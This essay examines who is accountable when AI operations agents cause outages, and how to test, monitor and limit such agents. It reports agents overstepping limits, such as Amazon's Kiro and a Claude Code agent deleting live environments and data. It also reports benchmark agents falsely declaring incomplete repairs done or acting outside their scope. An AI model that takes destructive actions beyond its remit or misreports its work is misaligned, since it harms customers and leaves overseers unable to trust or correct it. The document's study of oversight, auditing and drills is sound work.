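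| Who designed the safeguard? | Whoever let one engineer change a live service without a second approval | Amazon added the second approval afterwards |
| Who encouraged the use of the tool? | Amazon's leadership, which wanted 80% of employees to use Kiro weekly | Engadget reports the target, but nobody has shown that it affected this incident |

"User error" and "AI error" are both too simple, because the deletion required excess access as well as Kiro's decision to delete the environment. Amazon is right that a person with the same access could have made the same mistake, but that doesn't tell us how often a person would have chosen to delete everything. The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent’s mistake* (2026) reports that Kiro normally needs two people to approve a change before making it. A second engineer might well have stopped the deletion, regardless of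 who was to blame for proposing it.

Responsibility is easier to settle when the same person chose the agent, gave it access and let it run. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database*, describes how the engineer Alexey Grigorev used Anthropic's Claude Code to update a website. Because of a setup mistake on a new laptop, the automation misidentified what was safe to delete and erased the live site, including years of course data. Grigorev recovered the data with help from AWS and wrote that he had relied on the agent too much and removed checks that should have prevented the deletion. He had made all three decisions himself, but in a company each may fall to a different team.

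### Could it be nobody's fault?

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that no one can fairly be blamed for what some machines do. He starts from the idea that people are responsible only for what they control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine specifies in the manual how it will behave. If the machine behaves that way, the operator is responsible for the results, and if it doesn't, the manufacturer is. But a machine that learns while it works may do things that neither the operator nor the manufacturer could have predicted. Matthias's example is a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting.

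Having a person check each decision, so that someone answers for the outcome, can defeat the purpose of using a machine. Matthias considers a machine that diagnoses lung cancer in places without a senior pathologist, and points out that nobody would need the machine if an expert were available to check every diagnosis. On-call agents raise the same difficulty. The checkout team wants the agent to act at 02:00 because its engineers are asleep.

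Unlike Matthias's lift, an operations agent runs on a language model that normally doesn't learn during an incident, although its behaviour depends on the logs and notes it reads. Iyer also points out that suppliers often update models unannounced. The team may therefore be unable to predict which repair the agent will choose, but it can still decide which repairs are possible. If the agent's permissions allow it to delete the order database, the people who set those permissions had control over that risk, even if none of them expected the deletion. That seems enough to make them responsible for much of what follows.

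Other philosophers reject the gap altogether. *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* denies that technology creates one. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that there are too many responsible people rather than too few. On this view, a person must answer for a harm if they caused it and were obliged to guard against that kind of harm, even if they did nothing wrong. Kiener's example is a lorry driver who, through bad luck, hits a child. The driver isn't to blame, but it would be callous to say that the accident had nothing to do with him, and the parents are entitled to an explanation. With a self-driving lorry, the people who wrote the software, tested it, designed its alerts and used it may all owe an explanation.

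Kiener admits that this argument is not conclusive, and some philosophers deny that a faultless driver has anything to answer for. Kiener also addresses a slightly different problem from Matthias, who worried about unfairly holding people responsible for what they couldn't control. Kiener asks who owes an explanation, which is a lighter burden. Both could be right about the same outage, because five people may owe the shop's customers an explanation without any of them deserving punishment.

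A responsibility gap may occasionally be welcome, as *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* argues. If an outage left the servers able to handle only half the customers, an engineer might be glad to let an agent choose which half. But this argument would be a poor excuse for an ordinary failure such as a missing backup, where nobody faced a tragic choice.

The Irish Times (2023) reports Matthias's more recent view that closing the responsibility gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple. These companies are far removed from the on-call engineer, who is usually the easiest person to find when something goes wrong.

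### Blaming the nearest person

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when an automated system fails, the blame can fall on the nearest human operator, who had only limited control. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, but here a person absorbs the blame and protects the technology.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Operators switched off pumps that were helping to cool the reactor because they thought there was too much water in the system, when a jammed valve was actually letting it drain away. Early news reports blamed mainly human error. However, the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, and managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the trouble. The operators did make the accident worse, but other people had left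 them with misleading information.

Aviation rules can also concentrate blame on one person. In the United States the pilot in command is directly responsible for the aircraft, even on flights that the autopilot mostly controls. Elish points out that an autopilot officially counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the pilot then fails to cope with the sudden change, the failure is treated as the pilot's alone.

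Amazon defended Kiro in a similar way. CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* quotes the company as saying that Kiro "puts developers in control", because users configure what it may do and it asks for authorisation by default. By that standard, almost any harm Kiro does after a user has approved an action or loosened a setting is the user's error. Amazon may still have treated its engineer fairly, since an engineer who knowingly turned off the approval requests would deserve a large share of the responsibility. The public accounts don't make clear whether that happened.

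In a later case, who appears responsible depends on how far back the explanation goes. Amazon's shopping site had several outages in one week in March 2026. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* describes one as a six-hour failure of checkout, account access and pricing. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. If the explanation stops at the engineer, this is user error. A reviewer who goes one step further back will ask who maintained the wiki and why the tool presented old instructions as current. Amazon also said that its systems had let the mistake spread further than it should have.

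Nolan reports that an internal Amazon document originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, and that someone deleted the reference before the meeting to discuss them. Amazon says AI-written code caused none of the outages. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon would require more senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes, but Amazon denies this too.

Whatever Amazon decided, other companies will consider such a rule, and it can create a new crumple zone. If a senior engineer has an hour a day for reviews and receives 30 AI-assisted changes, each change gets two minutes. The engineer will still be named as the reviewer of every change, including any that takes down the checkout.

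Elish doesn't think this always happens. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. By the time those reports appeared, investigators had spent months tracing the fault. This suggests that companies should be slow to announce a cause in the first few days, when the operator's last action may be all anyone knows for certain.

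In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad and colleagues asked participants to assign blame for fatal accidents in which a person and a machine shared control of a car, with one driving and the other able to intervene. When only one of them made a mistake, participants put more blame on that one, whether it was the human or the machine. When both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less than when it alone had made one.

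An engineer who approves an agent's bad repair is much like the driver who fails to correct the car, since the agent chose wrongly and the engineer didn't catch it. If colleagues judge as the participants did, they will be too hard on the engineer and too slow to fix the agent. The experiment used imaginary road deaths, though, and engineers who know how often their agent is wrong might judge differently.

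### Information, time and the power to stop

Many companies will want a simple rule that a human is always accountable. Under this rule, customers know that they can get an answer, and the company can't blame its software. After its chatbot invented a refund policy, Air Canada argued that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity". As Iyer notes, a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable in 2024.

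But the rule doesn't specify which human is accountable. If the company picks whoever pressed the last button, it is deliberately putting the blame on someone who may have had little control over the failure.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, offer a better test. They wrote mainly about weapons but meant their account to cover other systems, such as self-driving cars. They argue that being "in the loop" is not enough. A person may be able to influence only an unimportant part of the process, may lack the information to do more than press a button when a light comes on, or may not understand what the system can do. Meaningful control requires two things:

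- *Tracking*: the system responds to the moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it.
- *Tracing*: it is always possible to trace the outcome back to at least one person involved in designing or operating the system.

Under these conditions, an agent could repair the checkout while everyone is asleep and still be under meaningful human control, provided that its limits reflect what the team cares about and were set by someone who understood the agent. An agent that asks for approval every time may not be under such control if the engineer approves whatever appears on the screen.

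The account is harder to apply when people's reasons conflict. The checkout team wants payments to work again, and the security team wants yesterday's fix to stay in place. An agent that tracks one team's reasons may ignore the other's. In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) finds the existing account ambiguous and tries to make it easier to use. Tracing has a weakness too, since a company can appear to satisfy it by writing a name on a form.

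For an on-call engineer, the test is whether they had the information, time and power to stop the agent. Suppose that on another night the agent proposes undoing a change to a setting. Ruth approves it on her phone, and payments resume. But the change had closed a security hole the day before. Undoing it reopens the hole, and an attacker uses it to steal card details.

| What Ruth needed | Blaming Ruth is fairer if | Blaming Ruth is unfair if |
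|---|---|---|
| Information | The request said that the security team had made the change the day before | The request said only "Restore the previous setting?" |
| Time | The agent would wait until she had read the history of the change | The agent would act after 60 seconds if she did nothing |
| Power to stop it | She could refuse, and the agent would then leave the setting alone | Only an administrator could stop the agent |

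Time can be short even without a countdown. If Ruth takes three minutes to read the history, the shop loses another 30 orders. A company that criticises engineers for slow approvals can't fairly complain afterwards that she didn't read it. Studies of drivers taking over from automation also suggest that someone who has just woken up may use the time poorly.

This test should not excuse every approver who claims to have been tired or rushed. If the warning was on the screen and Ruth ignored it, she is responsible for that. If she couldn't judge the proposal, she should have refused it or called someone who could. The company has to make those real options by accepting that some refusals will prolong an outage. If Ruth lacked the information, time or power to act, responsibility moves to whoever could have provided what was missing, but she still has to explain what she saw and did.

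### When the chart has only one name

Companies often record responsibilities in a RACI chart, which lists who is responsible for doing a task, who is accountable for it, whom to consult and whom to inform. Usually one person is accountable for each task, which works well when that person controls most of what can go wrong.

Iyer argues that no standard chart of this kind can cleanly settle who owns an agent's harmful action, because the model, the author of its instructions, the owner of a tool and the manager who gave approval may all have contributed. The card theft shows why. Suppose the chart names the head of the checkout team as accountable, and the review finds the following:

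| Contributor | What they did | What only they can explain |
|---|---|---|
| Model supplier | Released an updated model, which proposes undoing changes more often | What changed, and how the supplier tested it |
| Owner of the settings tool | Labelled every setting change "safe to undo" | Why the label ignores security fixes |
| Security team | Made the fix without marking it as one to keep | Why nobody told the checkout team |
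| Head of the checkout team | Let the agent propose undoing this kind of setting | What evidence made this seem safe |
| Ruth | Approved the proposal | What she saw, and what she took it to mean |

The head of the checkout team can answer one of these questions. They may not have known about the new model, and they can't order another team to change its tool. Holding them accountable for everything gives the company someone to blame but leaves most of the causes in place. Making all five accountable for the whole incident would be worse, since each could wait for the others to act.

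It makes more sense to keep one person accountable for the incident and also name someone for each decision that shaped it. The head of the checkout team would make sure customers get an explanation and the fixes are made. The tool's owner would answer for the label, and the security team would answer for failing to mark its fix. For the model, the chart should name the person in the company who decides when to accept a new version, because the supplier is unlikely to join a call at 02:00.

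Iyer similarly recommends assigning owners to what each tool is supposed to do, to the chain of actions an agent takes, and to the boundaries between teams. In Iyer's analysis, the worst gaps are at those boundaries, where one team's system treats another's uncertain output as fact. This finding comes from a model of how teams are organised, not from observing real teams, but Australia's Robodebt scheme is a real example. It treated estimates based on average income as people's actual income and raised about $1.76 billion in unlawful debts. Treating the label "safe to undo" as fact is the same mistake on a much smaller scale.

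Outside suppliers complicate the chart further. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) separates an agent's mandate, its authority to act for someone, from the power to keep it running or shut it down. A customer may hold the mandate while a vendor runs the agent. In this theory, the customer answers for what the agent does under the mandate. That is reasonable if the customer can withdraw the agent's authority immediately, but much less so if the customer has to email the vendor and wait. The chart should therefore list who can withdraw the agent's permissions, who can shut it down, and how to reach both at night.

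### Blameless review

Many software companies share Google's practice of blameless postmortems. John Allspaw, then at the online marketplace Etsy, explained the reasoning in 2012. Engineers can say what they did, saw, expected and assumed if they don't expect punishment, but if they do, they will leave out the details that a company needs to prevent the next accident.

This is compatible with accountability. Ruth has to explain the approval in full, and the tool's owner has to correct the label. Kiener's idea that people can owe an explanation without being at fault fits such a review fairly well.

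Public statements can undermine a fair internal review. An engineer may get a fair hearing inside the company, then read in the news that the company blames "user error". Colleagues who read the same story may be less open next time. Amazon says its Correction of Error process examines incidents, whether or not they affected customers, so that the company can learn from them. Saying "our access controls let one person delete a live system" would fit that aim better than blaming "user error", and would be just as accurate.

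Agents need different treatment in a review. An agent has no career to protect, so reviewers don't need to spare its feelings to get the truth. But its explanation may be no more reliable than the Replit agent's claim that it had panicked. Reviewers can learn more by rerunning the agent on the evidence it had at the time. Suppose it proposes undoing the security fix in 12 of 20 runs, which shows that the mistake was not a fluke. If the team adds a "security fix" label to the setting and the number drops to zero, the label is probably worth adding everywhere.

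Rerunning the agent only works if the company can still use the same model version and instructions. Even then, the agent may behave differently from one run to the next, so one rerun isn't enough.

A supplier may also be less candid than an engineer because it has to consider contracts and possible lawsuits. A company can hold a blameless review for its staff and still ask the supplier for compensation, preferably in a separate meeting. It should also use a separate process for the rare engineer who deliberately disables a safeguard after a warning. If the review itself can lead to punishment, people will focus on defending themselves.

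### What EU law requires

Under European law, a company can let an agent own an incident, but the company and its managers have duties that they can't pass on to an agent or an on-call engineer.

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed rules on human oversight, but they apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. The company that supplies such a system must design it so that people can understand its limits, avoid relying on it too much, override it and stop it. A deployer, meaning an organisation that uses the system, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, so a nominal overseer who can't stop the system would not satisfy the rules. The deployer must also monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months.

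Most operations agents are probably not high-risk under the Act. The closest high-risk category covers AI used as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure. The Act's introductory text lists systems that control fire alarms in cloud computing centres as an example, and excludes components used solely for cybersecurity. An agent that restores a shop's payment settings is almost certainly outside this category. An agent that controls fire protection or cooling in a large data centre might be in it, and its owner should get legal advice.

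The Act as adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these high-risk duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the start for this category until 2 December 2027 at the latest. A company whose agent might be covered should check the amended timetable before relying on either date.

Two other laws matter more for ordinary incidents, and they apply whether or not AI was involved. DORA, the Digital Operational Resilience Act, covers banks, insurers, payment firms and most other financial companies. NIS2, a cybersecurity directive, covers many organisations in important sectors, including energy suppliers, hospitals, cloud providers and online marketplaces. Each country puts NIS2 into its own law, so details vary.

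| | DORA | NIS2 |
|---|---|---|
| Management's duty | The management body has ultimate responsibility for technology risk | Management must approve and oversee security measures, and countries must make it possible to hold managers liable |
| Which incidents to report | Major technology incidents | Significant incidents, such as those that cause severe disruption or financial loss |
| First report | Within 4 hours of classing the incident as major, and within 24 hours of becoming aware of it | Early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of it |
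| Next report | Within 72 hours of the first report | Within 72 hours of becoming aware of it |
| Final report | Within a month of the latest interim report | Within a month of the 72-hour report |

Under DORA, a financial company also remains fully responsible for its legal duties when it buys technology services. The shop's payment provider, for example, couldn't excuse a failure by blaming the vendor of its operations agent. The shop itself may fall outside both laws if it sells only its own goods.

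It can be unclear when these deadlines start if an agent recognises an incident before any person does. Suppose an agent recognises a serious incident at 02:00 and no person hears about it until 08:00. If the company counts from 08:00, a regulator may disagree, since the company's own system had identified the incident six hours earlier. It is safer to count from 02:00, and safer still to have the agent page someone whenever an incident might need reporting.

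These laws put the main duties on the managers who approved the arrangement and paid for its safeguards, but after an outage, blame tends to fall first on the engineer who was awake. Managers who approve an agent's authority should record what they approved and why, because a regulator may ask and because it is unfair to leave the engineer to explain their decision.

### A record of who had control

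Good records would have settled much of the argument about Kiro. They would show whether Kiro asked for approval, what the engineer saw, and who had given the engineer's role so much access. Iyer notes that auditing an agent means reconstructing how it reached a decision, not just listing the commands it sent. To reconstruct who had control at each minute, a company needs to record:

- who had the duty to respond, command and authority to act, with the times at which each changed hands, including any period when nobody had them
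- every page and acknowledgement, and whether it came from a person or from the agent's own account
- the permissions and autonomy level actually in force, and who last changed them
- the versions of the model, its instructions and its tools
- the data the agent had read before each proposal, and the result of any safety check
- the exact request that each approver saw, when they opened it and what they answered
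- when each action started and ended, and what it changed
- every attempt to stop the agent, and when the stop took effect.

Accountability isn't on the list because it doesn't pass from person to person during the incident. Reviewers work it out afterwards from the rest of the record and from the decisions people made before the incident.

The certificate failure that Ruth took over at 02:20 shows what such a record can reveal:

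| From | Duty to respond | Command | Authority to change the checkout | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 02:00 | First engineer, who is asleep | Nobody | The agent, for the waiting time only | Paging log; the agent's permissions |
| 02:10 | Ruth | Nobody | The agent, as before | Paging log |
| 02:18 | Ruth | Nobody | The agent, which has stopped making changes; Ruth, for the certificate | Handover message; the gateway's list of changes |
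| 02:20 | Ruth | Ruth | Ruth | Ruth's acceptance; the change in the agent's permissions |

Nobody was in command for 20 minutes, and the shop lost about 200 orders. Ruth's name is on the incident, but she can't fairly answer for the first ten minutes because she hadn't been paged yet. The first engineer should explain the missed page. The checkout team should explain why its paging system waits ten minutes before trying someone else, and why the agent could change one of the two settings that might have been at fault but couldn't look at the other.

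The company should keep this record where neither the agent nor the people involved can edit it, and outside the systems that are likely to fail in the same outage. It should also save the agent's stated reasoning, labeled as the agent's own account.

The clocks used for the logs also have to agree. Suppose the cloud provider's log shows a deletion starting at 02:14:10, and the company's log shows an engineer pressing the stop button at 02:14:30. The engineer seems to have been 20 seconds late. But if the cloud provider's clock was a minute slow, the deletion began at 02:15:10, 40 seconds after the engineer had told the agent to stop.

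## Testing an arrangement before relying on it

A good record shows the checkout team what went wrong, but only after customers have lost orders. The team can find many of the same faults earlier by testing the agent on realistic failures and rehearsing transfers of control.

### Testing the agent

Google tests its agents every night on a changing set of recent incidents, and the results help it decide whether to release a new version. To score an agent, Google needs to know the right mitigation for each incident. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe three grades of answer:

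- Bronze answers come from programs that label incidents by rules of thumb.
- Silver answers also come from programs, but Google calibrates them against gold answers and sets a minimum quality.
- Gold answers have the approval of human experts.

Answers that take little effort to produce can give a false score. If an agent matches 90 of 100 bronze answers, and experts then find that ten of those 90 answers were wrong, the agent was right 80 times, not 90. Google therefore has experts review a varied sample of incidents to learn how far it can trust the lower grades of answer.

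A mitigation counts as correct only if it matches the reference answer exactly, including details such as which program to roll back and to which version. A language model separately grades the agent's reasoning and tool use. Exact matching makes sense for an agent that will act alone, but it also rejects other repairs that would have worked.

Google collects many gold answers when an engineer declares an incident mitigated. The system suggests what the mitigation was, and the engineer accepts, changes or rejects the suggestion. This saves a lot of work, but if a tired engineer accepts a suggestion without reading it, the system's guess becomes a gold answer. A team that copies the method should have a second person check some of the answers.

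Another limit of old incidents, as Clark and colleagues point out, is that recorded data doesn't respond to what an agent does, so it can't show whether a repair would have worked. To test a repair, a team needs a running copy of the service.

*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) tested ten combinations of model and agent software on 20 faults in running business applications, with 3,000 attempts in all. To pass, an agent had to restore the service under continuing traffic without changing anything outside its permitted scope, and the repair had to survive a restart or a repeat of the fault's trigger. The best combination passed 64.3% of the time.

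A team can learn more from the failures than from the score. In 1,638 attempts, the agent made every change in the reference solution, but 41% of those attempts failed. In about half of these failures, the agent stopped before the service had recovered. In most of the others, it failed a safety check, for example by setting a connection limit correctly and then raising it too far. Agents that had made only part of the repair nearly always declared it complete.

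A test that ends when the agent reports success would miss most of this. The checkout team should keep sending test orders after the agent finishes, restart the servers, and compare every setting with its earlier value. It should also confirm, as Fu and colleagues did, that each test passes with a known good repair and fails when nothing is done. Their benchmark has no false alarms, so the team should add some. Otherwise an agent that always repairs something will look better than it is.

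The team should also test with several faults at once. In *SRE-Marathon*, one agent handled 16.7% of faults from start to finish in runs with five faults, 6.7% in runs with ten, and none in runs with about sixty. Other conditions also differed between the runs, so load may not explain the whole decline. A rule-based program with no language model came second in the main comparison, which is a good reason to test any agent against a simple script.

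### What 300 clean runs prove

Suppose the agent takes no harmful action in *n* independent test runs. If its true rate of harmful runs is *p*, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

Upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 300 runs without a failure, the true failure rate could still be about 1%. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems such as robots, gives upper bounds of 13.9% after 20 clean runs and 5.8% after 50. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), which sets out a test of agents that manage computer networks, uses the rule behind these bounds to choose its sample size.

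An agent that did harm in 1% of incidents and handled 100 incidents a year would have a 63% chance of doing harm at least once in that year. If one of the 300 runs had been harmful, the upper bound on the rate of harm would be about 1.6%, and the team would need roughly 170 more runs without harm to bring it back to 1%.

Whether 1% is acceptable depends on the harm. It is probably fine for restoring the wrong setting on a checkout that has already failed. For deleting the order database, the team might want a rate below one in 10,000, which would take 30,000 clean runs. Removing the agent's permission to delete the database is much easier. The team can then try the deletion on a test copy, using the agent's account, to confirm that the system refuses.

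The formula also requires independent runs. If the team gets its 300 runs by repeating 20 incidents 15 times each, it learns much more about those 20 incidents than about new ones. For a new kind of incident, the effective number of runs may be closer to 20, which gives a bound of about 14%.

Rare, severe incidents are the hardest to test, because a sample of past incidents contains few of them. An agent may handle 300 ordinary failures perfectly and still act recklessly when the backups are failing too. The team has to write tests for such cases and count their results separately, since successful runs on easy incidents can't make up for having only three runs on hard ones.

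Repeated attempts within one incident weaken the inference further. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) analysed tests of whether an agent could complete a dangerous multi-step task. In one example, the agent fails all ten attempts at each of four steps. If every later failure sends it back to the beginning, those results support the claim, at 97.5% confidence, that it has at most a 1% chance of completing the task within 169 attempts. If it keeps its progress after a failure, they support the same claim for only ten attempts.

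An operations agent often keeps its progress when a step fails, because the settings it has already changed stay changed. This is a good reason to limit how many repairs it may try in one incident. The calculation also assumes that the agent is no more likely to succeed at a step in real use than in the test, which the test can't confirm.

When the model changes, most earlier test results no longer apply. Compared with taking no action, one method in *SRE-Marathon* increased disruption to users by about 50% with the model Kimi K2.5 and reduced it by 6.5% with GPT-5.6 Luna. Fu and colleagues found that models also fail in different ways. The two GPT-6 models often ran out of time, while several others more often changed things they shouldn't have. The checkout team should keep using a fixed model version if the supplier allows it, and rerun the tests before adopting a new version, new instructions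 or new tools.

### Can a new person take over?

*Software Engineering in the Agent Era* (Wang and Liu, 2026) defines two properties that a team can test. Takeoverability is whether a newly authorised person can identify the system's current state, get the necessary permissions, stop risky agents, restore service and assume responsibility. Resilience to absence is whether the system can continue safely, reduce its service automatically or wait in a controlled state while the responsible person is temporarily unavailable.

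They suggest testing takeoverability with a qualified person who isn't involved in the daily work. For the checkout, this could be Omar, an engineer from the team that runs the shop's search page. The checkout team breaks a test copy by installing the wrong certificate, lets the agent begin changing settings, and then pages Omar in the usual way. Nobody helps him unless he calls them as he would in a real incident.

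The times and pass marks below are illustrative, in minutes after the page:

| Task | Pass mark | Omar's time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| State what customers can and cannot do, and which changes are in effect | 5 | 4 | Pass |
| Stop the agent and confirm that none of its changes is still running | 7 | 6 | Pass |
| Obtain access to the certificate store | 10 | 19 | Fail |
| Restore payments and complete a test order | 20 | 26 | Fail |

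Omar repaired the checkout seven minutes after getting access. If he had got access on time, he would have finished by minute 17, so both failures have the same cause. The team should fix the access request, perhaps by letting the on-call engineer approve it, before spending money on training. Wang and Liu also recommend recording every undocumented dependency the newcomer discovers, such as a password that only one colleague knows.

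To test what happens when nobody responds, the team can have both on-call engineers ignore their pages for 30 minutes. The agent should restore the one setting it is allowed to change, and the checkout should start accepting orders for later payment. The gateway should refuse any riskier action. The paging system should reach the head of the checkout team within, say, 20 minutes. If the agent's acknowledgement silences the pages instead, the drill has found a serious fault without harming customers.

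Wang and Liu have not yet tested whether good results in such drills predict faster recovery from real incidents. People who know that a drill is coming will do better than people who have just woken up, so at least one drill should be a surprise. Drills are also much better at finding faults than at proving there are none. After 20 successes in a row, the upper bound on the failure rate would still be about 14%.

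A small survey suggests that many companies rely on human intervention they have never rehearsed. Faye (2026), in *Human in the loop is not yet an AI agent recovery plan*, reports the responses of 25 technology and security leaders. None of the 19 with agents in live use let them take high-risk actions without a person involved, but only four of the 25 had rehearsed an incident involving AI or agents.

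### Losing the agent

The agent may fail during the same outage it is supposed to repair, for instance because its model supplier is down. AWS's *AGENTOPS07-BP04 Implement break-glass operational runbooks* recommends emergency instructions for doing the work by hand. They should include the steps, the credentials, expected completion times, primary and backup contacts, and the conditions for returning to the agent. The team should store them somewhere that doesn't depend on the agent, with offline copies for the engineers on call.

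AWS also wants a clear trigger for using them, so that engineers don't lose time debating whether to. One of its examples is an agent error rate above 50% for 15 minutes. That would be too slow for the checkout, which would lose 150 orders in that time. AWS's other example, five minutes without any working agent, is a better starting point.

AWS recommends talking through the instructions every three months and carrying them out on a test system twice a year. The test-system drill matters more where engineers may be losing skills they no longer practise. In its drill, the checkout team could cut the agent off without warning halfway through a repair. The engineers would then have to work out what the agent had changed from the gateway's records alone. The drill should end with returning the work to the agent, since a team may otherwise have practised only switching it off.

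### Measures that mislead

After the agent has been in use for a few months, someone will probably ask whether the average repair time has fallen. Suppose the shop has 100 incidents a year, 90 easy and ten hard. The agent repairs the easy ones faster, but the hard ones now take longer because engineers have to untangle its failed repairs first:

| | Before the agent | After |
|---|---|---|
| Each easy incident | 20 minutes | 5 minutes |
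| Each hard incident | 120 minutes | 200 minutes |
| Average repair time | 30 minutes | 24.5 minutes |
| Average length of the outage a customer meets | 60 minutes | 164 minutes |

The average has improved by 18%, but customers are much worse off. The last row assumes that customers arrive at a steady rate and that each outage affects everyone who arrives during it, so longer outages affect more people. Brooker (2026) gives a similar example in *Meet Alice. Alice is impatient*. If half of all outages end within 30 minutes and one in a hundred lasts at least ten hours, the average repair time can be just over an hour, while the average affected customer experiences an outage that lasts about six hours.

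Average repair time is also noisy. In *Incident Metrics in SRE*, Davidovič used simulations and statistical analysis at Google to show that such averages are poorly suited to making decisions or tracking trends. An average can also combine very different kinds of work. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) found that low-severity incidents took the longest to mitigate because people left them open. An agent that cleared those incidents would greatly improve the average without helping many customers.

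A median repair time can leave out failed repairs. In *SRE-Marathon*, the coding agent Codex, running on GPT-5.6 Luna, had the shortest median repair time, at just under seven minutes, but that median covers only the 2.3% of faults it repaired.

Comparisons between incidents need care too. *DrP* (2025) reports that average repair time at Meta was 20% lower for incidents in which engineers used an automated investigation tool. But Meta did not assign the tool at random, so those incidents may have been easier. *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* also reports that repair times fell after an agent was introduced, though its researchers caution that many outside factors affect repair times. Google's A/B test found a smaller gain, 10%, but is better evidence.

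The checkout team would learn more by reporting easy and hard incidents separately, along with orders lost, the longest outages, and repairs that failed within a day.

A high approval rate is just as ambiguous. In *Autonomous Incident Response Works*, the consultant del Águila suggests letting an agent act alone after engineers have approved at least 90% of its proposals over 60 days, with a median approval time under five minutes. The agent must also have stayed within its permitted scope, and the team must have tested its rollbacks. These two conditions are sensible, but an engineer who approves everything unread would meet the thresholds for approval rate and time. Wang and Liu warn that reviewers have more reason to approve quickly as the queue of proposals grows.

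The team can test whether engineers catch bad proposals by planting some in a drill on a test copy of the system. Suppose engineers approve 95% of the agent's real proposals. If they refuse 18 of 20 planted ones, the high approval rate probably means the agent's proposals are good. If they approve 18 of the 20, the approval rate is almost no evidence of the agent's quality, and the approval step offers little protection.

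### Widening, freezing and withdrawing permissions

*Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes a model from Microsoft's network operations in which agents gain authority only after a sustained period of good results on five measures: success rate, repair time, unnecessary or wrong actions, automatic rollbacks, and how often people overrule them. If an agent fails too often on one kind of incident, the system automatically reduces its authority for that kind. If failures rise across all kinds, every agent can go back to only giving advice.

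Malik reports that the agents resolve more than 90% of well-understood failures by themselves. Fewer than 5% of their repairs were unnecessary, and none of those affected customers. These results are impressive, but Malik gives neither the thresholds nor the number of incidents, so nobody outside Microsoft can calculate an upper bound on the risk.

Reducing authority automatically is the best part of this design. A team under pressure may put off a meeting about an agent that is usually helpful, while a program will act the same night. For the checkout agent's permission to restore settings, the rules could look like this, with illustrative numbers:

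| Decision | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Widen to one more kind of setting | No harmful action in 300 test runs on many different incidents; in 27 of the last 30 suitable incidents, an engineer who had not seen the agent's answer chose the same repair; the team has passed both drills in the last three months; a named person approves |
| Freeze, so that the agent keeps its permissions but gains none | A drill is overdue; engineers overrule the agent more often than usual; the team is redesigning the checkout |
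| Withdraw, so that a person must approve every change | One harmful action, or any action outside the list; two failed repairs of the same kind in a month; a stop that does not work; a new model version goes live before passing the tests |

All the conditions for widening the agent's control must hold before it is widened, but any one of the conditions for freezing or withdrawing it is enough. A small shop might wait more than a year for 30 suitable incidents. It could stage failures to supply some of them, but it shouldn't count 60 quiet days as success, because handling two incidents in that time proves very little about the agent.

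If the team withdraws a permission from an agent, the agent should have to pass the tests again before regaining it. The team should also add the incident that caused the withdrawal to the tests, so that a later version can't repeat the mistake unnoticed.

Permissions can also grow without anyone deciding that they should. Del Águila calls this "scope inflation". A team lets its agent restart programs, then adjust their memory, then undo configuration changes on a test system, and finally undo them on the live one. Each step looks reasonable, so nobody reviews the total. The article doesn't measure how common this is, and it comes from a consultancy that sells help with such problems, but most people who have managed access to a computer system will recognise the pattern.

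Del Águila recommends a written list of allowed actions and services, which helps only if it matches what the agent can actually do. Every three months, someone outside the checkout team should export the agent's permissions from the cloud provider and the gateway and compare them with the last approved list. The reviewer should also look for permissions that are dangerous in combination, such as restarting servers and moving traffic.

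It is safer still for each permission to expire after a set period, such as 90 days, unless a named person renews it. Permissions should expire during working hours, with a warning a week before, so that the agent doesn't lose a useful one at 02:00. If nobody can explain why the agent needs a permission, the team should let it expire.
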